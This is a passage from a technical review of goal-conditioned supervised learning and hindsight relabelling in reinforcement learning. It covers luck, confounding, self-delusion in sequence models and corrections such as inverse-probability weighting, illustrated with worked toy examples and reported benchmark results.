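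These two games test the effect of luck less cleanly than gambling does. Their outcomes are almost binary, so luck alone need not change the ranking of actions, and each log mixes games from a strong player and a weak one. A policy conditioned on winning imitates the weak player's lucky wins as well as the strong player's skilful ones. ESPER probably gains much of its advantage by separating the players. On 2048, the average returns it learned matched the performance of the agents that generated the log.

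ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the world's dynamics, and it trains networks against each other, which can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns as goals. They point out that conditioning on an average may work less well for other goals, such as a target image.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues criticise ESPER for ignoring randomness in the rewards. They also object that it gives the same label to two very different behaviours with the same average return, so a policy may learn a mixture of them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned summary z of the rest of the run. Given the history and the current action, z must have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and the next state, which means that knowing z does not help to predict either. The summary can still contain information about the agent's later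 actions.

In practice, an auxiliary network measures how much the summary z helps to predict rewards and next states, and training penalises z accordingly. Earlier methods limited the total information in z without distinguishing what the agent did from what happened to it, so a limit strict enough to remove luck also removed information about the agent's behaviour.

To use the policy, the program samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each with a value function, and picks the z with the highest estimate. With perfect training, each estimate equals the average return the policy earns when conditioned on that z. The action with a 1% chance of returning 100 would then have a predicted return of 1, so the program would choose the action that always returns 10.

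The paper compares Dichotomy of Control with Decision Transformer on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent sometimes slips sideways from its intended direction. When 30% of the logged agent's actions were random, the two methods performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better, and at 70%, Decision Transformer was barely better than copying the logged actions. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. The paper acknowledges that Dichotomy of Control does not stitch together parts of different runs.

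Neither method corrects confounding. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control explicitly assumes that rewards and transitions have the same probabilities in the log as in the world, and a hidden common cause breaks that assumption. In the original river log, where the operator felt the wind, ESPER could cluster the runs by route. A run's cluster would then add no information about arrival beyond what the route already gives, so ESPER would have nothing to remove. It would use the log's misleading success rates and recommend the bridge.

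### How close to deterministic must the world be?

If nothing is random, an outcome cannot be due to luck. A small amount of randomness may therefore seem harmless, and Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show when that is true. They consider runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and make three assumptions:

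- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the logged runs earn the requested return.
- **Near determinism.** Each state and action has a usual reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state can be random.
- **Consistent requests.** After each step, the requested return falls by the reward just earned.

With unlimited data, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

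ε(1/α + 2)H².

If the world is fully deterministic and the designer requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the bound guarantees a small shortfall only when ε is very small. For example, if runs last 50 steps and a tenth of the logged runs earned the requested return, ε must be at most about 1 in 6,000 for the bound to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 5 points out of 50.

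The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor because, when runs reach a return only through luck, α is about as small as ε, and ε/α does not shrink as the environment becomes more deterministic. In one of the paper's examples, the logging agent chooses equally often between a sure reward of 1 − ε and a gamble that gives 1 with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, conditioning on a return of 1 produces a policy that always gambles and averages 0.01, when the sure reward would have given 0.99. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, but the designer has to know to choose that target. Dynamic programming requires neither that knowledge nor a nearly deterministic environment.

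Even without luck, a log may contain too few good runs to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. Random runs that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring, so the log contained few positive returns, if any, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre. On most of the standard datasets they tested, dynamic programming did better than return conditioning. Decision Transformer beat dynamic programming on a small set of human demonstrations with a simulated hand, where there was too little data to estimate values reliably. None of those tasks had random dynamics, so the comparison does not measure vulnerability to luck. Paster and colleagues make the same criticism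 of offline benchmarks in general.

### Repeating the procedure

Randomness causes another problem when GCSL collects new data and trains again. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with two goals and one decision. Each action reaches its own goal with probability α and the other goal with probability 1 − α, and the operator commands both goals equally often. Here α measures how reliable the actions are, not return coverage.

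Even if data collection starts with the best policy, one round of training produces a policy that picks the correct action only with probability α. Its success rate is α² + (1 − α)², and later rounds do not change it:

| Reliability of actions (α) | Best policy succeeds | GCSL succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

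Pooling gives each action a share of one half, and reweighting fully separates the two goals only in a deterministic world, where the wrong action never reaches the goal. When outcomes are random, the wrong action sometimes succeeds by luck, so the policy still gives it some probability. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policies cannot converge to the best one if, with one step left, two goals require different actions but every action has some chance of reaching each goal. "Diverge" in their title refers to this failure to reach the optimum, since the policy in the example settles after one round. That policy still ranks the actions correctly, so always taking its most probable action would succeed as often as the best policy.

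The last rows of the table suggest that the loss disappears as the world becomes deterministic. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove this more generally for GCSL and its relatives, treating Decision Transformer as a single round of the same procedure. In an environment close enough to a deterministic one, performance is nearly optimal after any fixed number of rounds. For the limit of endless repetition, they prove it in two special cases:

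- The starting situations include all the states and commands that matter for the result.
- Only one policy is optimal in those situations.

Neither condition is needed if each round mixes some uniformly random actions into the policy. The procedure can be unstable when the environment is far from deterministic. In some random environments, a tiny change to the transition probabilities causes a large jump in the success rate. All of these results assume finite environments, unlimited data and no neural network approximation.

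This is consistent with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, in which the world is almost deterministic and the policy still loses nearly everything, because the two papers measure success differently. Štrupl and colleagues count how often the policy fulfils its command. If the command is to earn exactly 1, the gamble is the correct choice because the sure option never pays exactly 1, even though that command poorly describes what the designer wanted.

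### The teleport maze

*OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning goal-reaching policies from logs, includes a maze that tests for luck. As *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains, black holes in the maze send the agent to a randomly chosen white hole, and one of the white holes is a dead end. An agent that counts on a lucky jump will sometimes get stuck. One version of the dataset contains only short runs, so reaching distant goals also requires stitching. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) uses the same six baselines as the benchmark. Their success rates for moving a point through two of the mazes, both with short runs, are:

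| Method | Teleport maze | Giant maze, no teleporters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning | 31% | 0% |
| Implicit value learning | 44% | 0% |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | 34% | 0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 25% | 0% |
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 9% | 50% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 4% | 0% |

Cloning came third on the teleport maze, but its score varied so much between training runs that it could have come second or fourth. So estimating values does not by itself protect a method from luck. An update that treats the best next state in the log as one the agent can choose will overvalue the teleporters. Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which learns a distance between states, was the only method to make progress in the giant maze, but it did badly on the teleport maze, possibly because a single lucky jump makes two distant places look close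 together.

Cloning's middling result fits the earlier analysis, since reaching a place is a yes-or-no goal. When a jump leads to the dead end, relabelling records the run as an example of how to reach the dead end and doesn't credit the teleporter with reaching the goal the run missed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck, because cloning also can't combine parts of different runs.

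### Conditioning on advantage

Recent work on robots conditions the policy on an estimate of how good the action was instead of the raw outcome. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, starts from demonstrations and adds the robot's own experience and human corrections. It trains a value function alongside the policy, uses it to estimate each action's advantage, and reduces that estimate to a yes-or-no label, which the policy receives as an extra input. Weighted GCSL instead uses advantage to decide how much each training example counts.

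The gambling problem shows why conditioning on advantage can help. The average return over the whole log is −2.17. Relative to that average, the large gamble has an advantage of −2.83, the small gamble −0.33 and the safe option +3.17. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage therefore always takes the safe option. An action's true advantage depends only on the state and the action, so conditioning on it does not select for lucky outcomes.

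This protection depends on how the designer estimates the advantage. If the estimate is the return of a single run minus the average for that state, every winning gamble gets a positive label. The policy would then choose each gamble a quarter of the time and average −1.38, which is worse than it would get by requesting a return of exactly 1. To avoid this, the estimate has to average over many similar situations or use a value function that does.

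An advantage estimated from a confounded log is wrong in the same way as the success rates used to compute it. In the original river log, the bridge has an advantage of +0.05 and the detour −0.05, so the policy would always take the bridge.

The review *Physical AI* (October 2026) presents advantage conditioning as an alternative to standard online methods, which need many samples and can be unstable for large robot models. In the workflow it describes, the robot collects a batch of experience, the designer updates the policy offline, and the team tests the new policy on the physical robot before the next round. This test could expose the mistake about the bridge.

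## What goes wrong when the trained model acts on its own predictions?

Even a model that predicts its log perfectly can fail when it chooses actions itself. Somebody else chose the actions in the log, and those choices carried information about whatever they knew. The model's own actions carry no such information, so a model that treats both kinds of action the same way uses its own guesses as evidence about the world.

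### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

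The model predicts the expert perfectly: either box half the time, and a prize every time. Now suppose the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. If the model conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the choice says nothing about the boxes:

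P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a *self-delusion*. To show where it comes from, they compare the two posteriors after the model has also seen the outcome o:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. An action is evidence about θ when the expert chose it, but not when the model chose it without knowing θ. Both formulas keep the last factor, because the consequences of an action are informative whoever took it. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives both boxes zero probability, because the expert never found a frog.

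The right formula depends on the causal order. If somebody waited for the model to pick a box and then always hid the prize in it, the model's certainty would be justified. The records would look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the order from some other source.

### Repeated mistakes

When there is only one decision, the model's false certainty does no harm because it arises after the model has picked its box. It does harm when the model has another decision to make. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert without being told which arm is best, although it remembers its earlier pulls and what they paid.

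Suppose its first pull is arm 3, which pays nothing:

| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Probability for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After it, conditioning on the pull | 33% | 17% |
| After it, intervening on the pull | 8% | 23% |

The missing payout should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, to a third. But the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given other arm, so a model that conditions on its own pull also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the failure makes the model more likely to pull arm 3 again.

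Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each rule. Arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. When the model conditioned on its past pulls, it settled on arm 1 in one run and on wrong arms in the other two. In one of those two runs, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model intervened on its past pulls, it tried several arms and then settled on arm 1 in all three runs.

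The correct rule for a sequence is therefore to draw each action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ),

which conditions on past observations and intervenes on past actions. This amounts to *Thompson sampling*, a well-known way of balancing exploration against reward. The model draws one value of θ at random according to its current probabilities, acts as the expert would if that value were true, updates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. Under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy, including the expert's mistakes. On the slot machine, it ends up pulling the best arm 60% of the time.

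To train a model to follow this rule, Ortega and colleagues let the model act while an expert who knows θ states, at each step, what they would have done. Training scores the model on the expert's answer, but the run continues from the model's own action. A stored log cannot replace the expert because, if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different θ. Ortega and colleagues left the offline case as an open problem.

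### A commanded goal is also an action

A goal-conditioned policy has one more unobserved input, the goal. Ortega and colleagues remark that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it leads to false inferences about hidden variables. They say this is why planning by conditioning on a goal fails in general.

In the bridge log, where the operator could feel the wind, 490 of the 850 arrivals were on calm days. Conditioning on arrival therefore raises the probability of calm weather from 0.5 to 0.49 / 0.85 = 0.58, but asking the robot to arrive does not change the weather. Once the robot has also chosen the bridge, the probability of calm rises to 1. No bridge run in strong wind arrived, so the policy learned how to act on the bridge only from calm days.

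This false inference explains only a small part of the robot's failure. Suppose the designer removes it by holding the chance of calm at 0.5, but still imitates the successful runs in each kind of weather. Those runs used the bridge in 450 of the 490 arrivals on calm days and in none on windy days, so the policy takes the bridge 0.5 × 450/490 = 46% of the time instead of 53%. It arrives 66% of the time instead of 64%, while a robot that always took the detour would arrive 80% of the time. The corrected policy is Thompson sampling with a single decision. It samples the weather at random, then acts as an informed operator would in that weather. This helps only if the robot gets further attempts and can use what it has learned.

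The false inference can also be harmless. In the coin-toss log, conditioning on arrival raises the probability of calm even further, to 450/650 = 0.69, but the routes still rank in the correct order after normalisation.

Ortega and colleagues also state the main objection to their own argument, which is that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden variable. If the robot's camera shows trees bending in the wind, neither the goal nor the robot's own actions can add false evidence about the weather, so conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. For this reason, they expect that self-delusion will not matter much in many practical domains. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it holds, and the observations have to reveal the variable *before* the decision that depends on it.

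### Retraining on the model's own runs

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that a designer doesn't need the expert if the model can act in the real environment and retrain on the results. When the model chooses without seeing the hidden variable u, its actions are independent of u, so the new log is unconfounded even though it still omits u. In these runs, P(u | a) equals P(u), and the success rate of each action equals P(g | do(a)).

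The bridge robot can recover in this way. If each round of training uses only the newest runs, the bridge's share falls from 53% to 41%, 31% and 22%, and continues towards zero. Keeping the old log slows this down. After the robot adds 1,000 of its own runs to the operator's 1,000, the share falls only to 48%. A robot that always takes the most probable action never recovers, because it uses only the bridge and therefore records successes only there. The argument also requires the environment to draw the hidden variable afresh for each run.

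Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a padlock game that had 15 switches. The code's first ten digits were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The expert players knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games learned that the padlock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches. In its own games, it predicted success after flipping switches whose correct positions it could not infer.

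The team measured this by the divergence between the predicted and true chances that the padlock would open. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, had these effects:

| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

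The first value is the natural log of 4, which is the divergence when a model is certain of success but the true chance is one in four. Retraining removed most of the false confidence but hardly helped the model open padlocks. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once covers only six of their 32 possible settings, or 19%, so both models probably made little more than one pass through the switches. The experiment supports the claim about prediction better than any claim about performance.

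Douglas and colleagues analyse the problem of continuations in the same framework and call it *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model picks its first action as if a less competent player will make the later moves, as the docking robot did when it preferred the kerb. They trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and conditioned it on winning against a random opponent. When it moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games, counting a draw as half a win. They also prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy if there is a single yes-or-no goal, the recorded state contains everything relevant, and the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

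Ortega and colleagues seem to predict the opposite for language models, warning that retraining a model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two claims concern different data. In the padlock game, the environment determines whether the padlock opens, but when a model writes both a claim and the text that follows from it, nothing outside the model corrects either. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is called Maxwell and then treats the name as known, because people who write a name usually know it. They did not test this on a full-scale language model.

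### Recovering within a run

Retraining corrects a policy between runs, but a policy with memory might also correct itself during a run by observing the effects of its actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when this works, using a version of the five-armed machine in which each pull produces an unreliable signal of whether the arm was the right one. The experiments varied how often the signal and the expert were wrong, and compared a learner that conditions on its past pulls with one that treats them as interventions.

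After 2,000 rounds, the intervening learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in some settings and locked on to a random arm in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. The boundary lies where the false evidence from the learner's own pulls outweighs the true evidence from the signal. Suppose the expert pulls the right arm 60% of the time, as before, and the signal is wrong with probability f. A learner that is locked on to a wrong arm pulls that arm 60% of the time and the right one 10%. In each round, the log odds of the wrong arm against the right one change on average by

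0.6 · (ln 6 − F) − 0.1 · (ln 6 + F), where F = (1 − 2f) · ln((1 − f)/f).

This is zero when f is one seventh. If the signal is wrong less often than that, the learner eventually recovers from its mistake. If the signal is wrong more often, the mistake reinforces itself, and collecting more observations within the run doesn't help. Swamy and colleagues found that the conditioning learner tolerated more noise when the expert made more mistakes. An expert's pulls are weaker evidence if the expert is often wrong, so the learner's own pulls mislead it less.

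A learner trained on its own runs can provably match the expert's average performance eventually, under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden variable, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes. For behavioural cloning from a log, the bound on the loss instead adds up the errors over the whole run, and in some problems the loss is provably that large.

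The bridge robot meets neither condition if it makes one delivery, because it learns about the wind only by failing to cross. If it made ten deliveries on the same day, it would learn from one failed crossing to take the detour for the other nine.

Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps made it worse, as history did for the driving policies that de Haan and colleagues discussed. Performance did not drop sharply when history was added with DAgger, which runs the learner and asks the expert to label the situations it reaches.

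Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, look for a way to do this without asking the expert. They expect the delusion to be small when most of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from how the environment responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's actions. An expert who never varies in a noisy environment is a bad case. So is a hidden variable that always affects the expert's choices but affects the environment only in certain places. Their method has three steps:

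1. Let a policy that does not know the hidden variable explore the environment, and train a network to infer the variable from how the environment responds.
2. Apply that network to the expert's recorded runs, and train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state and the inferred variable.
3. In use, alternate between updating the inference and acting on it.

The exploring policy has no access to the hidden variable, so the network never learns to treat actions as evidence about it. On the five-armed machine, the method closely matched the correct intervening policy. On three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander in which the hidden variable could swap the left and right engines, it clearly outperformed ordinary cloning with memory. It matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third. These tests used unlimited generated expert data, so they do not measure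 how well the method would work with a small log.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only under very strong assumptions. The log must contain infinitely many runs of infinite length, the hidden variable must stay fixed within each run, and every run must visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. The learner can then work out from each run how the environment behaved and what the expert did there, and imitate the experts whose environments match its own observations. A real log of short, competent runs does not meet these conditions. Because experts avoid bad actions, it contains little information about what those actions would have done.

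### Relabelling the logs of language agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied hindsight relabelling to language agents, which are language models that browse websites, use tools or act in simulated worlds. Their methods differ in how much of the record they change.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) lets the model rewrite both the goal and the steps. If the agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star, the model writes a short plan for fetching the star and stores it in memory, without changing the network's weights. In a text-based grid world, this raised the average reward by 80% over an agent without memory. In a task that required questioning simulated colleagues, it also beat an agent without memory but was 4.6% less accurate than the best alternative. When the agent carried out 40 of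 the rewritten plans from the grid world, 34 reached their goals. Running the plans is a better check than asking a model whether they look right, because it shows what happens when the agent takes the planned actions.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels failed runs as successes at a different task and uses them to build a written knowledge base. The share of successful runs in its data rose from half to about two thirds, and success rates improved on every benchmark tested.

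*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) changes only the request in the record of a failed run and keeps the rest for training. A careful search for a supplier that ends just above the user's price limit becomes an example of how to answer a request with a higher limit. On website and tool-use tasks, models trained on both these examples and successful runs did 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points better than models trained on the successful runs alone. Training on the same failures without relabelling did much worse, so the gain did not come from the extra volume of data. Two language models had to agree that each run satisfied its new request, and human raters accepted at least 96% of the resulting labels.

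Those judges check that the outcome occurred and that the new request fits it. They cannot detect when the agent succeeded by luck or because of something missing from the record. Confounding by hidden knowledge is probably a small problem in Ding's data, however, because the agent that made the log was a language model. It could react only to the text it was given, and the record contains its observations and written reasoning. Relabelling mainly removes the original request, which influenced every later step.

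The same applies to agents that learn from their own runs. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot policy's failures during training, so that the policy can make progress on a task it cannot yet solve. *RELACE* (2026) has a language agent's own model score each of the agent's actions twice, once in the original context and once with the final outcome added. The change in score resembles the ratio used for normalisation. *RELACE* does not need to observe the environment's hidden state. The agent chose from its context alone, so the hidden state could affect the choice only through that context, and any other effect it had on the outcome was luck. But the model's estimate of how an outcome should change the score comes partly from text by people who knew more than they wrote down.

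A direct test for hidden information would give the logging agent a private fact, such as which colleague holds a document, and delete that fact from the log before relabelling. Hu and colleagues, *BREW* and Ding instead report gains over other training or memory methods. Those gains are good evidence that failed runs contain useful examples, but they provide little evidence about logs made by employees, or by stronger agents with private tools, whose reasons are missing from the log.

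## When does the relabelled objective recover the intended policy?

GCSL with normalisation picks the action most likely to reach the goal if five conditions hold:

| Condition | What it secures | An example that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded inputs block every backdoor path from action to outcome | An action's success rate in the log equals its success rate when somebody sets it | The operator who felt an unrecorded wind |
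| Coverage | The log contains evidence about every action of interest in every relevant state | Doctors who never give mild cases the expensive treatment |
| Normalisation, or a log in which habit does not distort the choice | Frequent actions gain nothing from being frequent | The parcel robot that used the belt for 90% of its runs |
| The logged continuation ranks actions as the policy's own would | An action does not look bad because of mistakes the policy won't repeat | The docking robot, whose ramp runs came from unskilled operators |
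| The policy has the same information in use as in training, in similar circumstances | The success rates still hold when the policy acts | A policy trained with a wind reading and used without one |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A policy trained on a mildly confounded log can still rank the routes across the river correctly, and Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee for deterministic worlds that doesn't require normalisation. The conditions also assume a yes-or-no goal, because asking for an exact return can favour actions that achieved it by luck unless the world is nearly deterministic.

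### A proof for one decision

Suppose the policy makes a single decision in state s, and the goal g sometimes followed from s in the log. If the inputs block every backdoor path, the log has coverage and the designer normalises, then the action with the highest ratio π(a | s, g) / β(a | s) also has the highest P(g | s, do(a)). The proof takes three steps:

1. With perfect training, normalisation gives the ratio P(g | s, a) / P(g | s). Coverage makes the division possible, because β(a | s) is then above zero.
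2. Let u stand for the unrecorded conditions that affect the outcome and that the action does not change. Then P(g | s, a) = Σ_u P(g | s, a, u) · P(u | s, a). Because s blocks every backdoor path, the action carries no further information about u, so P(u | s, a) = P(u | s). With that substitution, the sum is P(g | s, do(a)).
3. The ratio therefore equals P(g | s, do(a)) / P(g | s). The denominator is the same for every action, so the same action maximises both quantities.

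Multiplying the ratio by P(g | s), the share of all runs from s that reached the goal, gives the success rates themselves.

The proof assumes unlimited data. In a real log, if the agent took an action only once and succeeded, that action has an estimated success rate of 100% and ranks above an action that succeeded 900 times out of 999. In practice, coverage requires enough records of each action to estimate its success rate reliably.

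The result also applies only if the unrecorded conditions are as common when the robot is deployed as they were in the log. In the coin-toss operator's log, half of the days were calm and the detour correctly ranked first. If 90% of days are calm during deployment, the bridge succeeds 90% of the time and becomes the better route. The detour still ranks first in the log, even though the log contains no confounding.

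### When more decisions follow

With several decisions, the ratio ranks actions by how often the goal followed when the logging agent made the remaining decisions. This ranking is still correct if the logging agent's later success rate is the same fraction of the trained policy's wherever the action leads. In the docking example, when somebody else sets the first action, the operators succeed 48% of the time after the kerb and 60% after the ramp, which are 0.6 times the trained policy's rates of 80% and 100%.

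The order can change if the logging agent was bad at one particular task. For example, if it failed to open a certain door half the time and the trained policy never fails, every route through that door looks half as good as it is, and a slower route with no door may rank higher. Dynamic programming avoids this problem.

### When the log records the confounder

If the log contains the common cause and that variable will also be available to the policy at deployment, the designer should add it to the policy's input, as with the wind reading from the depot.

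Sometimes the variable is available only in the log. For example, an analyst might match each run to the records of a weather station, although the robot itself has no sensor. The policy can't take the wind as an input, but the designer can still use the wind to reweight the training data. Each record gets a weight of 1/β(a | s, u), one divided by the probability that the operator would take that action in that wind. The designer then trains without u. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. In the log of the operator who felt the wind, it gives:

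| Wind | Route | Runs | Weight per run | Weighted runs | Weighted arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Bridge | 450 | 1.11 | 500 | 500 |
| Calm | Detour | 50 | 10 | 500 | 400 |
| Strong | Bridge | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Strong | Detour | 450 | 1.11 | 500 | 400 |

The weighted log has the same proportions as the coin-toss log, so the success weights are the true rates of 0.5 and 0.8. A policy trained on the weighted arrivals takes the bridge 38% of the time and the detour 62%, and its greedy version always takes the detour.

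The calculation works in general because the operator's probability cancels. For each action, the weighted share of successes is

Σ_u P(u | s) · β(a | s, u) · P(g | s, a, u) / β(a | s, u) = Σ_u P(u | s) · P(g | s, a, u) = P(g | s, do(a)).

Weighting therefore removes the behaviour policy's preference for some actions over others, as well as the confounding. If a designer then also normalised by the original β(a | s), the objective would penalise actions for being frequent in the logs.

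The same weights correct the medical example if the hospital later adds severity to its records. A policy that does not take severity as an input then chooses aggressive treatment 56% of the time, and its greedy version always chooses it.

### When the weights fail

Inverse-probability weighting needs coverage for every value of u, which is stricter than coverage in the log as a whole. If the operator judged the wind perfectly, the log would have 500 bridge runs in calm weather and 500 detour runs in strong wind, all with a weight of 1. The weighted successes would be 500 for the bridge and 400 for the detour, so the bridge would score higher. No weight can make up for the missing detour runs on calm days. The calculation in effect counts them as failures, and the designer can't tell this from the output.

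Rare combinations cause a milder version of the problem. The 50 calm detour runs count as much in total as the 450 calm bridge runs, so a few lucky or unlucky results among them can move the estimate a lot. If a model of the operator estimates a probability as 5% when it is really 10%, those runs get twice the weight they should. Capping the weights is a common precaution, but it brings back some of the confounding. In the bridge log, the detour still leads by 600 weighted arrivals to 500 with a cap of 5, but it trails by 480 to 500 with a cap of 2.

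Long trajectories make the weights much less stable. To judge one action followed by whatever the logging agent did next, a single weight is enough. To judge a whole sequence of actions under a new policy, the designer has to multiply the weights for all the steps:

1/β(a₁ | s₁, u₁) × 1/β(a₂ | s₂, u₂) × … × 1/β(a_T | s_T, u_T).

Suppose the logging agent takes the desired action 90% of the time at every step. Only 0.5% of 50-step runs follow the desired sequence throughout, and each of those has a weight of about 194. A log of 10,000 runs contains about 50 useful runs. If the agent chose between two actions by coin toss, the weight would reach about a million after 20 steps.

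Da Costa Cunha and colleagues avoid the product by adjusting the probabilities of the next state and reward for the confounder at each step, then working backwards through the steps using dynamic programming. This requires the current state to contain everything that carries over from earlier steps. A wind that lasts all day violates that requirement unless the state includes it, because one gust is evidence about the next.

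### Data the learner collected itself

Logs from the learner's own runs are safer than logs from people. The learner computes each action from its inputs and a random number, so if the log stores those inputs, it contains everything that influenced the choice except the random number. Nobody can list everything a human operator noticed. The learner can also store the exact probability of each action it took, so the weights don't have to be estimated, and it can take occasional random actions to provide coverage.

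The stored inputs must include both the commanded goal and any memory the policy had of earlier steps. Relabelling removes the commanded goal from the training examples, but that goal is still a common cause of the actions in a run.

Suppose the robot in the corridor example takes the left corridor on 90% of office runs and 10% of storeroom runs, and the left corridor is again blocked one day in five. Of the runs that take the left corridor, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% end in the office. Of those that take the right corridor, only 10% do, because most were heading for the storeroom. The relabelled policy therefore takes the left corridor for 88% of office requests, although the right one is always open.

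Here the command is a confounder that the log records, so the same weights apply. Weighting each first move by one over its probability given the command brings the rates to 40% for the left corridor and 50% for the right. Both rates are low because, in the hall, half of the robots still turn towards the storeroom, but the right corridor now ranks first. A task with only one decision would not need the weights, because the command could affect the outcome only through that decision.

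### Proxies for an unrecorded cause

Sometimes the log omits the common cause but contains a *proxy*, a variable related to it. Suppose the robot's camera shows a flag at the river that indicates the wind correctly 80% of the time. If the operator chose the route from the flag alone, adding the flag to the input blocks the path completely, because the wind could affect the operator's choice only through the flag.

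If the operator felt the wind directly, the flag is a noisy measure of the wind they felt. Comparing the routes on days with the same flag reading, then averaging over the readings, gives an estimated success rate of 83% for the bridge. That is lower than the 90% in the raw log, but still above the detour's 80%. If the flag were right 95% of the time, the estimate would be 66%, which is still too high but ranks the routes correctly.

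An analyst who knows the flag's error rate can recover the true answer. Of the 500 bridge runs, 370 had a "calm" flag and 130 a "strong" one. If the flag is right 80% of the time, 450 of those runs must have been on calm days and 50 on windy days. The same calculation for the arrivals and for the detour reconstructs the whole table, including the hidden column. This works only if the flag's errors are unrelated to the route and the result, given the wind. A camera that reads the flag less reliably from the bridge would break that assumption, and the log might contain no sign of it.

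Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that PACE, their proxy-adjusted method for logged data, earned 65% more reward under confounding. They also report that another of their methods, which infers the confounder from the trajectory, closed the entire gap between a standard agent and an oracle. They designed their test environments to contain a known kind of confounding, so the results are good evidence that such adjustments can work, but they do not show how often a real log contains a suitable proxy.

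Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, apply the idea to goal-conditioned policies, although their confounder sits in a different place. They consider a hidden variable z that influences both the state and the goal, such as the shape of the object a robot has to lift. This creates the path s ← z → g → a. A policy trained on cubes may then fail when the shape changes, because the states and the goals change together. Since z is unrecorded, they use a learned causal graph as its proxy:

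1. From recorded transitions, learn which parts of the state and which actions influence each part of the next state.
2. Use that graph to compress the state, leaving out parts that neither the agent nor anything relevant can influence, such as a block that nobody can move.
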